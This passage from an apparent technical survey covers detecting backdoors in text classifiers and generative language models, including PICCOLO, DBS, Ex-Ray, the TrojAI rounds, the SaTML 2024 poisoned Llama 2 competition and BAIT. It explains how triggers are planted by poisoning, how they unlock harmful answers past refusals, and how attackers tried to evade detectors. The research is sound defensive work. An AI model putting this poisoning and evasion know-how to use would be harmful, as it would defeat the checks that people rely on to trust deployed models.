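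1. **Find where the word shows up.** Insert the word into half of a set of sentences and train a linear classifier to recognise those sentences from the summary alone. Its weights, θ, show which numbers in the summary reveal the word.
2. **Find what the label depends on.** Vary one number in the summary at a time, much as ABS does with neurons, and record how far the target's score moves relative to the original label's. The results form a second list, I.
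3. **Compare the two.** Multiply the matching entries of θ and I and add up the products. A total above 170 means that the model is poisoned.

In the model with the seven-word trigger, the word "belief" had a total of 193, while the highest total in a clean model was 119. An ordinary BERT model also records which words are present, and linear classifiers recognised 500 random words from its summaries with an average accuracy above 90%. Unlike an ordinary model, a poisoned model has learned to treat a trigger word as evidence for the target label.

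Both the word-level search and the sensitivity test improved PICCOLO's accuracy. On the April 2021 test models, accuracy was 0.907, but it fell to 0.819 when the search used separate tokens and to 0.769 without the sensitivity test. However, a model can fail the sensitivity test while most of its trigger remains unknown. In 21 of the 24 poisoned training models from that round, the top 20 candidates included at least one real trigger word, but not necessarily the whole trigger.

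### Results on 3,839 models

Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 1,907 clean and 1,932 poisoned models across seven architectures. Its AUC was around 0.9, compared with 0.70 for GBDA and 0.53 for T-Miner, a detector that Azizi and colleagues proposed in 2021.

T-Miner finds candidate trigger words with a second model instead of a gradient search. It trains this model to rewrite random strings of words, changing as little as possible, so that the suspect classifier gives the target label. It then collects the words that the rewriter adds most often and tests them on the classifier. The defender doesn't need any clean sentences. On the "immensity" model, however, the rewriter added words such as "minority", "concord" and "robbers", none of which worked more than 30% of the time.

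T-Miner had an accuracy of 0.88 on 103 models of the type its developers had used, small recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, compared with 0.43 to 0.59 on the TrojAI transformers. PICCOLO reached 0.94 on the recurrent networks. Both types of model took text as input and produced labels, so a larger and different network was enough to make T-Miner fail. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who tested T-Miner on only some of the models because it took about 50 minutes for each.

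PICCOLO's success depended on the form of the trigger. The table gives the share of poisoned models that PICCOLO detected. The May 2021 models did named-entity recognition, which means labelling words that name people, places and so on.

| Round | Character triggers | Word triggers | Phrase triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021, sentiment | 96% | 83% | 68% |
| April 2021, sentiment | 93% | 90% | 84% |
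| May 2021, named entities | 100% | 94% | 84% |

The phrases in the March round were meaningful and sometimes long. PICCOLO missed most of the models whose trigger was a 31-word sentence about civilisations encountering an "Outside Context Problem". The April phrases were random words, which Liu and colleagues found easier to detect. When a model had several triggers, PICCOLO flagged it 93% of the time, because finding part of any one trigger was enough.

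The method worked even on two attacks that have no fixed trigger. Hidden Killer changes a sentence's structure. It might turn "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the poisoned model responds to the opening clause. Combination Lock replaces words with synonyms according to a secret pattern. PICCOLO's accuracy was at least 0.90 for both attacks on every combination of dataset and network.

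PICCOLO could detect these backdoors because the rewriting introduced recognisable words. In one film-review dataset, "when you" appeared 3 times in the clean training sentences and 120 times in the poisoned ones. The model could learn to respond to the phrase, and PICCOLO could find it. These results therefore don't show that PICCOLO would detect a trigger with no characteristic words, such as a subtle change of tone.

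An attacker can also choose words outside PICCOLO's dictionary. When the trigger words came from a larger dictionary of 14,000 or 21,000 words, detection fell to 58% and 53%, respectively. It recovered to at least 83% when the defender's dictionary included those words, but Liu and colleagues did not have enough memory to go beyond 21,000 words.

### DBS

Dynamic bound-scaling (DBS) searches for a sequence of tokens that works as a trigger. During the search, Shen and colleagues let each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all 30,522 tokens in the vocabulary, and gradually force each mixture into a single token.

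Each token j has an adjustable score w_j. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ)

The model then receives the sum of all the token embeddings, each multiplied by its weight α_j. The number λ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights similar, and a low one gives nearly all the weight to the token with the highest score. A vocabulary of three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, shows the effect:

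| Temperature λ | "river" (score 2) | "lamp" (score 1) | "seven" (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At a temperature of 2, the mixture is about half "river" and corresponds to no word, while at 0.25 it is almost exactly "river". Lowering the temperature gives more weight to whichever token has the highest score, even if that token is wrong, so DBS has to keep adjusting the scores as the temperature falls.

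Starting at a low temperature would produce real tokens straight away, but usually the wrong ones, because the search gets stuck at one of the loss's many separate low points. Most of these are at tokens that don't activate the backdoor. At a high temperature, the loss changes more smoothly, and a wide range of token mixtures around the true trigger also activate the backdoor. As the temperature falls, this range narrows but still contains the trigger.

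DBS also has to detect when its search is stuck in a local minimum. This is normally impossible in a gradient search, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. But here the attacker has trained the model to give the target label when the trigger is present, so the true trigger must have a very small loss. A search that settles on a high loss must therefore be stuck in a local minimum.

At regular intervals, DBS checks whether the loss is below a fixed bound. If it is, DBS halves the temperature. If not, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the scores so that the search resumes from a different point. It accepts a trigger only when every position holds a single token and the loss is still below the bound.

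Shen and colleagues tested DBS on a smaller set of models, removing each of these features in turn. DBS flagged too many clean models without the falling temperature and missed too many poisoned ones without the return to higher temperatures.

DBS runs the search for each label and flags the model as poisoned if the lowest loss falls below a cut-off. This replaces Neural Cleanse's comparison between labels, which cannot identify an outlier when there are only two. It assumes that forcing a label is much easier in a poisoned model than in any clean one. Choosing the cut-off also requires models already known to be clean or poisoned. Shen and colleagues set it for each task using a quarter of TrojAI's labelled training models.

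They tested DBS on 1,584 TrojAI models (the results section gives 1,548) and compared it with four other methods. At every step, UAT uses the gradient to estimate which real token will work best and moves to it. ASCC searches through mixtures, as DBS does, but uses a penalty to push them towards single tokens. The other two were a genetic algorithm and T-Miner. The table shows accuracy on the test models.

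| Task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic algorithm | T-Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (April 2021) | 0.954 | 0.854 | 0.766 | 0.798 | 0.520 |
| Named entities (May 2021) | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.686 | 0.638 | – |
| Question answering (September 2021) | 0.905 | 0.783 | 0.695 | 0.667 | – |

DBS took 200 to 600 seconds per model, about as long as UAT and ASCC. Its advantage over UAT, a simpler search, was large on two tasks but under two percentage points on named entity recognition.

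The recovered triggers were also close enough to the real ones to help repair the models. Shen and colleagues retrained 60 poisoned models not to respond to the recovered triggers. This cut the success rate of the attacker's own triggers from at least 95% to between 3% and 9%, and slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary text.

DBS was also tested against three stealthier attacks, using a further 120 models. With a cut-off of 0.3, its accuracy was 0.95 on Hidden Killer and 1.00 on Combination Lock. The third attack, SOS, also trains the model on pieces of the trigger with their correct labels, so that only the complete trigger works. This leaves fewer partly working triggers to guide the search. DBS reached an accuracy of 0.875 on SOS, but only with the cut-off raised to 1. A defender who didn't know which attack had been used would not know which cut-off to use.

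Shen and colleagues also tried to evade DBS by training the backdoor less intensely, so that even the true trigger kept a moderate loss. The strongest version reduced detection accuracy to between 55% and 65%, but it also reduced the attack success rate to between 43% and 53%. A milder version had a success rate of about 80%, but DBS still classified at least 80% of the models correctly.

*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient search with a large language model, which proposes triggers and receives the suspect classifier's loss as feedback. In one example, the language model picked out the odd abbreviation "cf" from several training sentences, inserted it into other sentences, and changed their labels. Retraining on the proposed triggers lowered the average attack success rate from 93% to 14%. But the method starts from the poisoned training data, which a buyer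 of a finished model doesn't have, and Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with PICCOLO or DBS.

### Scores in the TrojAI text rounds

PICCOLO and DBS showed that trigger reconstruction could work on text, but other detectors in the same competition were less reliable. Reese and colleagues report these results for two teams in the first three text rounds, with AUC first and cross-entropy in brackets.

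| Round | Purdue | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021, sentiment | 0.94 (0.33) | 0.95 (0.31) |
| April 2021, sentiment | 0.94 (0.26) | 0.79 (0.79) |
| May 2021, named entities | 0.92 (0.30) | 0.83 (0.51) |

Purdue used PICCOLO in all three rounds, and its AUC was 0.92 again on question answering in September 2021. Its scores on the separate holdout models were similar, so the team had probably not overfitted its detector to the test set. Purdue's AUCs on text were slightly higher than the 0.90 to 0.92 it had reached on image classifiers. The rounds are not strictly comparable, but Purdue had rebuilt its search, and its scores did not fall with the change to text. Reese and colleagues note that moving to a new kind of data took the teams significant work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

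Indiana was slightly ahead in March but far behind in April, though the task was the same. Its April cross-entropy was worse than if it had answered 50% every time. One possible reason is that the March training and test models shared many triggers, which Liu and colleagues say allowed a classifier trained on the training models to recognise backdoors in the test models. The number of training models also dropped from more than 1,600 in March to 48 in April. Having fewer shared triggers or fewer training models would hurt a detector that had learned from examples, but the scores alone don't show that either caused Indiana's decline.

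Purdue also benefited from the March overlap. Its entry in that round added a trained classifier to PICCOLO. Without that classifier, PICCOLO's accuracy on the test models was between 0.86 and 0.89. The March AUC of 0.94 therefore overstates how well the search would have done on unfamiliar triggers.

### The premises that still held

The text rounds clearly violated only the second of Neural Cleanse's five premises, that the input is continuous. The other four held well enough for a redesigned search to work.

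The defender could still list the possible targets, because a sentiment classifier has two labels and the named-entity models had four to six categories. Many of the named-entity triggers changed only one category into another, so the defender had to consider ordered pairs of categories. Four categories make 12 pairs and six make 30, far fewer than in TrojAI's traffic-sign models.

Most triggers were short, and detection was worst for the longer ones. A trigger worked on most inputs, or at least on most inputs of the class it was meant to change, so 20 sentences were usually enough to recognise one. Clean models rarely had a short phrase that forced a label as reliably as a planted trigger did. Both detectors relied on this because each used a fixed cut-off to separate poisoned models from clean ones.

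The text rounds therefore tested what happens when the input changes from pixels to words, but they did not test a comparable change in the output. Both PICCOLO and DBS search for a trigger t that minimises

ℓ(y, f(x with t inserted))

where x is a clean sentence and y is the suspected label. Their innovations concern t, which has to become readable text. They can take y from a short list and repeat the search for each entry. A generative language model offers no such list. When the Purdue team later adapted DBS and four similar searches to look for the trigger and the target text together, their average AUC was 0.61.

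## Planted triggers and accidental ones

Finding a pattern that forces a model's output doesn't show that anyone planted it. The antler patterns that made clean CIFAR-10 models output "deer" are natural trojans, which are patterns that force an output in a model nobody attacked. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability" because "trojan" implies that someone intended it.

Natural trojans overlap with adversarial examples and spurious correlations, which are both better known. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to fool a model, usually with a change computed for that one input. A natural trojan works on many inputs, as most planted triggers do. A spurious correlation is a link a model has learned from its training data between a class and something incidental, such as cows and grass. It leads to a natural trojan if adding the incidental feature reliably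 changes the model's answer. Reese and colleagues imagine a classifier of aerial photographs that has learned to associate football pitches with schools. An army that knew this could build a pitch on its base so that the model would classify the base as a school. A natural trojan can also come from a feature that really belongs to the class, such as a deer's antlers.

A planted trigger differs from a natural trojan in that somebody trained the model to respond to it. A defender who has only the finished model can't see how it was trained, and has to use the pattern and the model's response to infer whether the trigger was planted.

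### Small patterns in clean image classifiers

In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean ImageNet model they downloaded from a public collection. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of a photograph made the model label 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another kind of bird. When enlarged, the patch looked something like a junco's eye and beak. Neural Cleanse assumes that clean classes need clearly larger patterns than the attacker's target does, but this patch covered only about 1% of a standard-size image.

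TrojAI's artificial traffic signs made such patterns common. In one clean model from the August 2020 round, two classes were both blue octagons and differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that resembled one of the symbols and caused the model to classify images of one class as the other, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as poisoned. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in that round had natural trojans that were hard to tell from planted triggers.

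Limiting the search to very small patterns would avoid many of these false alarms, but the planted patches in that round covered from 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patterns of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

Natural trojans can take forms other than patches. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues took 20 types of backdoor attack from the literature and looked for similar weaknesses in normally trained models. They found natural counterparts to most of the attacks.

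Accidental patterns can also hide a real backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) reports that a search such as Neural Cleanse often settles on an accidental pattern with properties similar to the planted trigger's, and so misses the backdoor. The paper's own detector compares the suspect model with a copy repaired using a small set of trusted images. Both remain vulnerable to similar accidental patterns, but only the unrepaired model should still respond to a planted trigger. Even so, Lukas and Kerschbaum found that on larger models both detectors could often flag the backdoor without recovering the exact trigger. On smaller models, Neural Cleanse often missed the attack, but when it detected the attack, it recovered the trigger accurately.

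### Clean models that most detectors misjudged

Reese and colleagues looked for natural trojans by examining the detectors' mistakes. For each of the first 12 TrojAI rounds, they took every team's best entry and picked out the clean models that at least half of these entries got wrong. In most rounds, these made up between 4% and 14% of the clean models. In the August 2020 round, there were only 2 among the 72 clean test models, although Liu and colleagues had reported many natural trojans in the training set. The best entries may have discounted natural trojans, since Purdue's entry in that round included a filter for them.

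The misjudged models tended to have stronger training on adversarial examples. This is surprising because Liu and colleagues say IARPA introduced adversarial training in the December 2020 round to suppress natural trojans, and ABS did raise fewer false alarms in that round than in the one before. Adversarial training may remove some accidental patterns while making the remaining models harder to classify. In the sentiment round of March 2021, half of the 36 misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used. But many models with the same settings were classified correctly, and the study didn't establish that the misjudged ones contained natural trojans.

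A second study tested directly for accidental triggers. The researchers optimised patches to make each of the image classifiers from September 2022 misclassify signs consistently. They tried three patch sizes, placed the patches on the sign or in the background, and repeated each attack five times. Large background patches worked well on both clean and poisoned models, probably because the model treated the patch as the main sign.

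The most informative patches were small ones on the sign itself, which resembled TrojAI's planted triggers. Some of these worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models, but many of them did so by activating the planted backdoor. Where the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches above 80% produced the same wrong label as that trigger. After the researchers set aside patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, none of the small patches on signs worked 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. The patch results for clean and poisoned models then looked alike.

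Reese and colleagues conclude that natural trojans were weaker than planted triggers and didn't distort the competition's scores. The evidence supports this well for small patches in that round, but the round was an easy test of it because most detectors had misjudged only one of its 108 clean models. The hummingbird patch also reached 78%, close to the 80% mark, in a model not built for a competition.

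Reese and colleagues also propose a way to measure natural vulnerabilities without searching for a pattern. They fix the true class and test whether the model's error rate depends on something that shouldn't matter, such as the time of day. If the error rates are p among n images taken in a certain period and p′ among n′ other images, the score is

S = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p* is the error rate for all the images together. A score far from zero means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. They trained a model on satellite photographs and found a score of −14.3 for military facilities when they compared pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning with the rest. The method assumes that the time of day is independent of other features of the image. If pictures from that hour mostly came from one region, for example, the region might explain the difference.

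### Comparing a trigger with the target class

The Purdue team added a filter called Ex-Ray to its detector. Ex-Ray checks whether a trigger found by a scanner such as ABS merely supplies the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. The junco patch does, because it adds a junco's eye and beak, but a purple polygon that turns one traffic sign into another probably doesn't.

Ex-Ray makes the comparison inside the network, because the same feature can appear in different places in different images. Suppose a trigger turns class V, the victim, into class T, the target. Let a_V and a_T be the activations at one layer for an image of each class, and let B be the rest of the network. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest mask M over the layer's features that satisfies both of these conditions:

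B((1 − M) · a_V + M · a_T) = T

B((1 − M) · a_T + M · a_V) = V

Swapping the masked features between the two images must also swap their labels. As in Neural Cleanse, a mask value between 0 and 1 blends the two images' features. Liu and colleagues require the swap to work in both directions because a label can change either when features of T appear or when features of V disappear. A search in one direction might find only one of these causes.

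Ex-Ray computes the mask twice. M₁ separates ordinary images of V from ordinary images of T, and M₂ separates images of V from the same images with the trigger added. It then measures how much the two masks overlap:

overlap = Σ min(M₁, M₂) / min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

Suppose M₁ is (1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0). If M₂ is (1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0), the smaller entries at each position add up to 1.5. The entries of M₂, the smaller mask, also add up to 1.5, so the overlap is 1.5 / 1.5, or 1. The trigger uses only features that already separate the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. If M₂ is (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 1), the overlap is 0.5 / 2.5, or 0.2, which suggests a planted trigger. Because the search for a mask can go wrong, Ex-Ray also accepts a trigger as natural if each mask works in place of the other at least 80% of the time. It classifies a model as clean if all the triggers the scanner found are natural.

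Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on TrojAI's training models. They set ABS to search for large triggers so that it would miss few backdoors and raise many false alarms. Each cell gives the result for ABS alone, then the result with Ex-Ray.

| Round and trigger | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020, patch | 254 → 198 of 276 | 218 → 19 of 552 | 0.71 → 0.88 |
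| August 2020, filter | 260 → 204 of 276 | 293 → 32 of 552 | 0.63 → 0.87 |
| December 2020, patch | 235 → 200 of 252 | 208 → 46 of 504 | 0.70 → 0.87 |
| December 2020, filter | 213 → 149 of 252 | 334 → 39 of 504 | 0.53 → 0.81 |
| February 2021, patch | 137 → 105 of 143 | 355 → 53 of 504 | 0.44 → 0.86 |
| February 2021, filter | 331 → 242 of 361 | 376 → 46 of 504 | 0.53 → 0.81 |

Accuracy rose by 17 to 41 percentage points. The peer-reviewed version, *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), describes the accompanying increase in missed backdoors as small. For the December filters, however, the detector went from catching 85% of poisoned models to catching 59%, a drop many buyers would consider large.

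The team had more freedom on the competition's hidden test models, because it could tune ABS and Ex-Ray together on the training sets. In the same three rounds, adding Ex-Ray raised the AUC from 0.74, 0.82 and 0.55 to between 0.89 and 0.90. Ex-Ray also cut Neural Cleanse's false alarms on the August 2020 patch models from 332 to 73, though correct detections fell from 180 to 127.

Ex-Ray mislabels a planted trigger as natural when the trigger happens to resemble the target class. In one poisoned model, a red border distinguished the target class from the victim class, and the planted trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray labeled it natural. Ex-Ray makes the opposite error when two classes are so similar that almost any disturbance turns one into the other. The disturbance then needn't contain any feature of the target, and Ex-Ray labels it a planted trigger.

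An attacker can make planted triggers harder to distinguish from accidental ones by training the model so that triggered images produce activations like those of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on one CIFAR-10 model. They still detected the backdoor at every attack strength that left the model usable, but at the strongest of these they also flagged 65% of the clean models. The attack reduced the poisoned model's ordinary accuracy from 89% to 82%.

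Natural trojans also proved harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models not to respond to the triggers they had found, then measured how large a new trigger had to be. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers, but only from 26 to 60 for natural ones, and the clean models lost more accuracy. This makes sense if a natural trojan relies on features that the model needs for its ordinary task.

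### Why generative models make the problem worse

Ex-Ray needs ordinary examples of the target class to compare the trigger with. If the target is a particular sentence from a generative language model, no class of prompts ordinarily leads to it, so there are no such examples.

Accidental triggers should also be far more common in generative models than in image classifiers. An image classifier has to give the same answer for a great variety of images, so one pattern is unlikely to change its answer on all of them. A generative model's output is supposed to depend on its prompt, so a search only has to find a prompt that makes each token of the target the most likely one in turn. That prompt doesn't have to be readable or resemble anything the attacker chose.

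There are also an enormous number of possible prompts. Llama 2's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows roughly 4 × 10⁶⁷ sequences of 15 tokens. Even if only one in 10⁵⁰ produced a given target, about 4 × 10¹⁷ sequences would work. Nobody has measured the true share, but these numbers explain why a search can succeed without finding anything similar to the attacker's phrase. Reese and colleagues note that very few studies have looked at natural trojans in large language models.

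### A thousand planted triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023 tested whether contestants could recover planted triggers from a generative model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the setup and results. The organisers used two sizes of Pythia, an openly available language model, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to respond to 1,000 triggers, with ten different triggers for each of 100 target texts.

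Contestants knew much more than a buyer would. They had the poisoned model, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 and could submit 20 guesses for each target. Since they already knew that the model was poisoned, the challenge tested whether they could recover triggers, not whether they could detect a poisoned model.

The organisers scored the guesses in two ways. Recall measured how closely they matched the planted triggers. For each planted trigger, the organisers took the guess with the most similar wording and averaged these similarities:

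recall = average over planted triggers y of (highest BLEU(x, y) among guesses x)

BLEU is a score from 0 to 1 devised for machine translation. It counts the words and short runs of words that two texts share, and penalises a text that is too short. If a target had two planted triggers and the best guesses scored 0.5 and 0.1 against them, recall would be 0.3. The other score, the success rate of the guesses, used BLEU to compare the text that the model produced after each guess with the intended target. A contestant's final score was the average of recall and success rate.

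| Method | Recall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |

All of these methods use gradients to choose tokens, and the winners used an improved version of GCG. Most contestants had success rates near 100%, and even simple searches that didn't use the model's gradients could find working triggers.

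The winners' guesses almost always produced the target, but their wording was no closer to the planted triggers than that of sentences chosen without looking at the model. Maloyan and colleagues report that randomly sampling sentences similar to the example triggers would have given a recall of 14% to 17%, because such sentences share some words with the planted triggers by chance. BLEU gives little credit for a paraphrase, so a guess with the right meaning could have scored poorly, but the contestants' search had no obvious way to favor the right meaning.

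When Maloyan and colleagues started searches from known planted triggers in the practice models, they could easily find nearby strings that produced the target more reliably. The organisers trained the final models to respond more specifically to the planted triggers, which made such strings harder to find but didn't eliminate them. DBS, the search for triggers in text classifiers, treats a very low loss as a sign of a backdoor. In these generative models, a low loss didn't distinguish the planted trigger from other strings that worked.

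Planting the backdoors left some trace. One team noticed that a search for a trigger converged much faster if it started from a known trigger for a different target, even when the two triggers had nothing apparent in common. The team used this to find working triggers more quickly, but still didn't find the planted ones.

### Five models with a common origin

Contestants came much closer to the planted triggers in a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five poisoned versions of Llama 2, including the one whose attention Reese and colleagues later examined. Each model refused harmful requests unless they ended with its own secret string, which the organisers had planted by poisoning a quarter of the training examples.

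Contestants had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each model. The organisers added it to every question in a hidden test set and scored the answers with a reward model, a separate network trained to give safe answers high scores and harmful ones low scores. They averaged the scores for each model and added up the five averages, and the lowest total won. The table shows the top three of the 12 valid entries.

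| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |

Mitka recovered the fourth model's trigger exactly and all of the fifth model's except its final exclamation mark. On the first model, the best string anyone found was little more than half as effective as the planted trigger.

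The two leading entries relied on the fact that all five models had started from the same base model. The tokens in each trigger had appeared unusually often in one model's training data, so both teams expected these tokens' embeddings to have changed more in that model than in the other four. For each pair of models, TML measured the distance between each token's two embeddings and kept the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances. A model's candidates were the tokens kept in all four of its comparisons. This reduced the vocabulary from 32,001 tokens to between 33 and 62 for four of the models, and to 480 for the first model. With 50 candidates there are about 310 million five-token strings, compared with 3 × 10²² for the full vocabulary.

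Mitka used the same idea, along with a hint that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For the fifth model, the comparison revealed only fragments of the trigger, and he guessed the rest by completing the phrase.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a buyer is unlikely to have several models that differ mainly in their poisoned data. They also point out that poisoning 5% of the examples is enough for this attack, and that their rate of 25% may have made the triggers easier to find. The third-placed team, Cod, didn't compare the models' embeddings. Its strings were fairly effective on four of the models but didn't closely resemble the planted triggers.

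The fourth model also shows that a string's effectiveness reveals little about whether it was planted. TML's string made that model's answers more harmful than the planted trigger did, yet the two had no token in common. TML found this string with gradients instead of the embedding comparison. Random strings also had some effect in the organisers' preliminary tests, lowering every model's average score (the first model's fell from 2.8 to −0.5). Since all five models were poisoned, the competition doesn't show how well the same searches would have done on clean models trained to refuse harmful requests. A defender would need to know this before treating an effective string as evidence of a backdoor.

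### What a flag means when few models are poisoned

False alarms matter much more outside a competition because poisoned models are presumably rare there. Suppose a detector flags 90% of poisoned models and 5% of clean ones. About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, so a set of 1,000 would contain about 500 of each kind. The detector would flag about 450 poisoned models and 25 clean ones, so about 95% of its flags would be correct.

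Now suppose that only one model in 1,000 is poisoned. A set of 10,000 models contains 10 poisoned ones, of which the detector flags 9. It also flags about 500 of the 9,990 clean models. A flag is then right only about 2% of the time, although the detector is exactly as good as before. (A pass is reassuring, but it was likely anyway. It lowers the probability that a model is poisoned from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500.)

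The same calculation applies to the Ex-Ray results. On the August 2020 models with patch triggers, ABS alone flagged 92% of poisoned models and 39% of clean ones. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, about one flag in 430 would be correct. With Ex-Ray, the rates were 72% and 3.4%, and about one flag in 49 would be correct. Ex-Ray makes a flag almost nine times as likely to be correct, but a company that discarded every flagged model would still discard about 48 clean models for each poisoned one.

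At this base rate, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models could flag only about one clean model in 1,100 if even half its flags are to be correct. TrojAI's test sets were too small to confirm such a low rate. The largest of the first 12 had 252 clean models. Even if this detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level, and only about 7% of its flags would then be correct.

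Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if the two detectors made unrelated mistakes. If both had the same error rates, a model flagged by both would have about a 24% chance of being poisoned, up from about 2% for a model flagged by the first. But a natural trojan can cause false alarms in both detectors, as the blue octagons did in ABS and Neural Cleanse, and the second flag would then add little evidence.

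## Searching generative models for the attacker's output

Neural Cleanse, PICCOLO and DBS all test possible targets one at a time, but a generative language model has far too many to try. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the attacker could have chosen any of about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token outputs.

### Looking for the trigger and the target together

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by adapting five existing methods to search for the trigger and the target at the same time. Four of them (GCG, GBDA, PEZ and UAT) had also featured in the 2023 challenge. The same group had developed the fifth, DBS, for text classifiers.

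The adapted search relies on the fact that a trigger with a fixed target makes the model give the same answer to every prompt. It adds a ten-token candidate trigger to a set of ordinary prompts and adjusts it until the model's probabilities for the first output token are as similar as possible across the prompts. The most likely token becomes the first token of the suspected target. The search appends this token to every prompt and moves on to the next one. At each stage it minimises

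Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ pⱼ) − Σ log P(target tokens found so far | prompt i with the trigger)

Here pᵢ is the model's next-token distribution for prompt i, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ. The formula includes the second sum because a change to the trigger that helps with the fourth target token can undo progress on the first three.

In practice the search could not satisfy both aims. Shen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a target sentence defending animal cruelty. They ran four of the methods for 1,000 steps each. The loss fluctuated, especially when the search moved to a new token, and ended at around 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the real trigger and target.

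The five methods did little better than chance on a set of 122 models, about half of them poisoned. Their average AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.64, with an overall average of 0.61. DBS did best at 0.64, though it had classified more than 90% of TrojAI's text classifiers correctly. On the 30 models trained on one of the datasets, 11 of the 15 AUCs were exactly 0.5. Shen and colleagues designed the joint search and were comparing it with their own new detector, so someone else might have adapted the old methods more successfully.

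### Keeping the list of targets short

A defender can avoid the joint search if the model has only a few possible responses. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) presents a trigger search that needs a small set of clean prompts for each response the attacker might have chosen. The defender can easily collect these prompts for a model that labels reviews as positive or negative, but not for one that generates open-ended text.

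The method also handles a kind of natural trojan common in text. The word "magnificent" makes any sensible model more likely to classify a review as positive, so a search that accepted it as a trigger would flag clean models. The method therefore excludes words strongly associated with the target on their own. An attacker could presumably use an excluded word as the trigger, but it would then sometimes appear in ordinary reviews.

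This approach treats a generative model as a classifier, so it keeps Neural Cleanse's first premise, that the defender can list the targets. This is common. According to *ICLScan* (2025), which presents a different detector, most existing backdoor defences for large language models mainly target classification.

### Why the target is easier to find than the trigger

BAIT, a detector built by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the attacker's target output without looking for the trigger. They call this method target inversion.

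The method uses a side effect of how generative models learn. Suppose the attacker's target is "We have kidnapped you". The poisoned examples train the model to write "We" after a prompt that contains the trigger, then "have" after "We", and "kidnapped" after "We have". At each later step, the model can predict the next word from the trigger or from the target words already written, and it learns to use both. A defender who appends the first word of the target to an ordinary prompt may therefore get the rest of the target without the trigger. Image classifiers don't have this side effect because their target is a single label.

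Shen and colleagues derive a lower limit for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over training prompts with and without the trigger, that the model continues the first t − 1 tokens of the target with the next one. For every token after the first, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) · (1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The target has m tokens, the vocabulary has |V| tokens, and ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned. The model gives the whole target with probability α when the trigger is present, and gives the whole expected response to a clean example with probability β. For a Llama 3 model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10, the limit is at least 0.78 for each token.

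Poisoning one example in a hundred has such a strong effect because the last term in the denominator, the chance of finding the beginning of the target in a clean response, is only about one in a million here. The derivation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples and that all wrong tokens are equally unlikely. This is reasonable for "We have kidnapped", but many ordinary answers begin with "We have" or "We are". Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the limit when the assumption fails.

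### How BAIT scans a model

The limit doesn't apply to the target's first token, so BAIT has to try every token in the vocabulary as a possible start. The defender needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights. The scan works as follows:

1. **Choose a start.** Take one token from the vocabulary and append it to every prompt.
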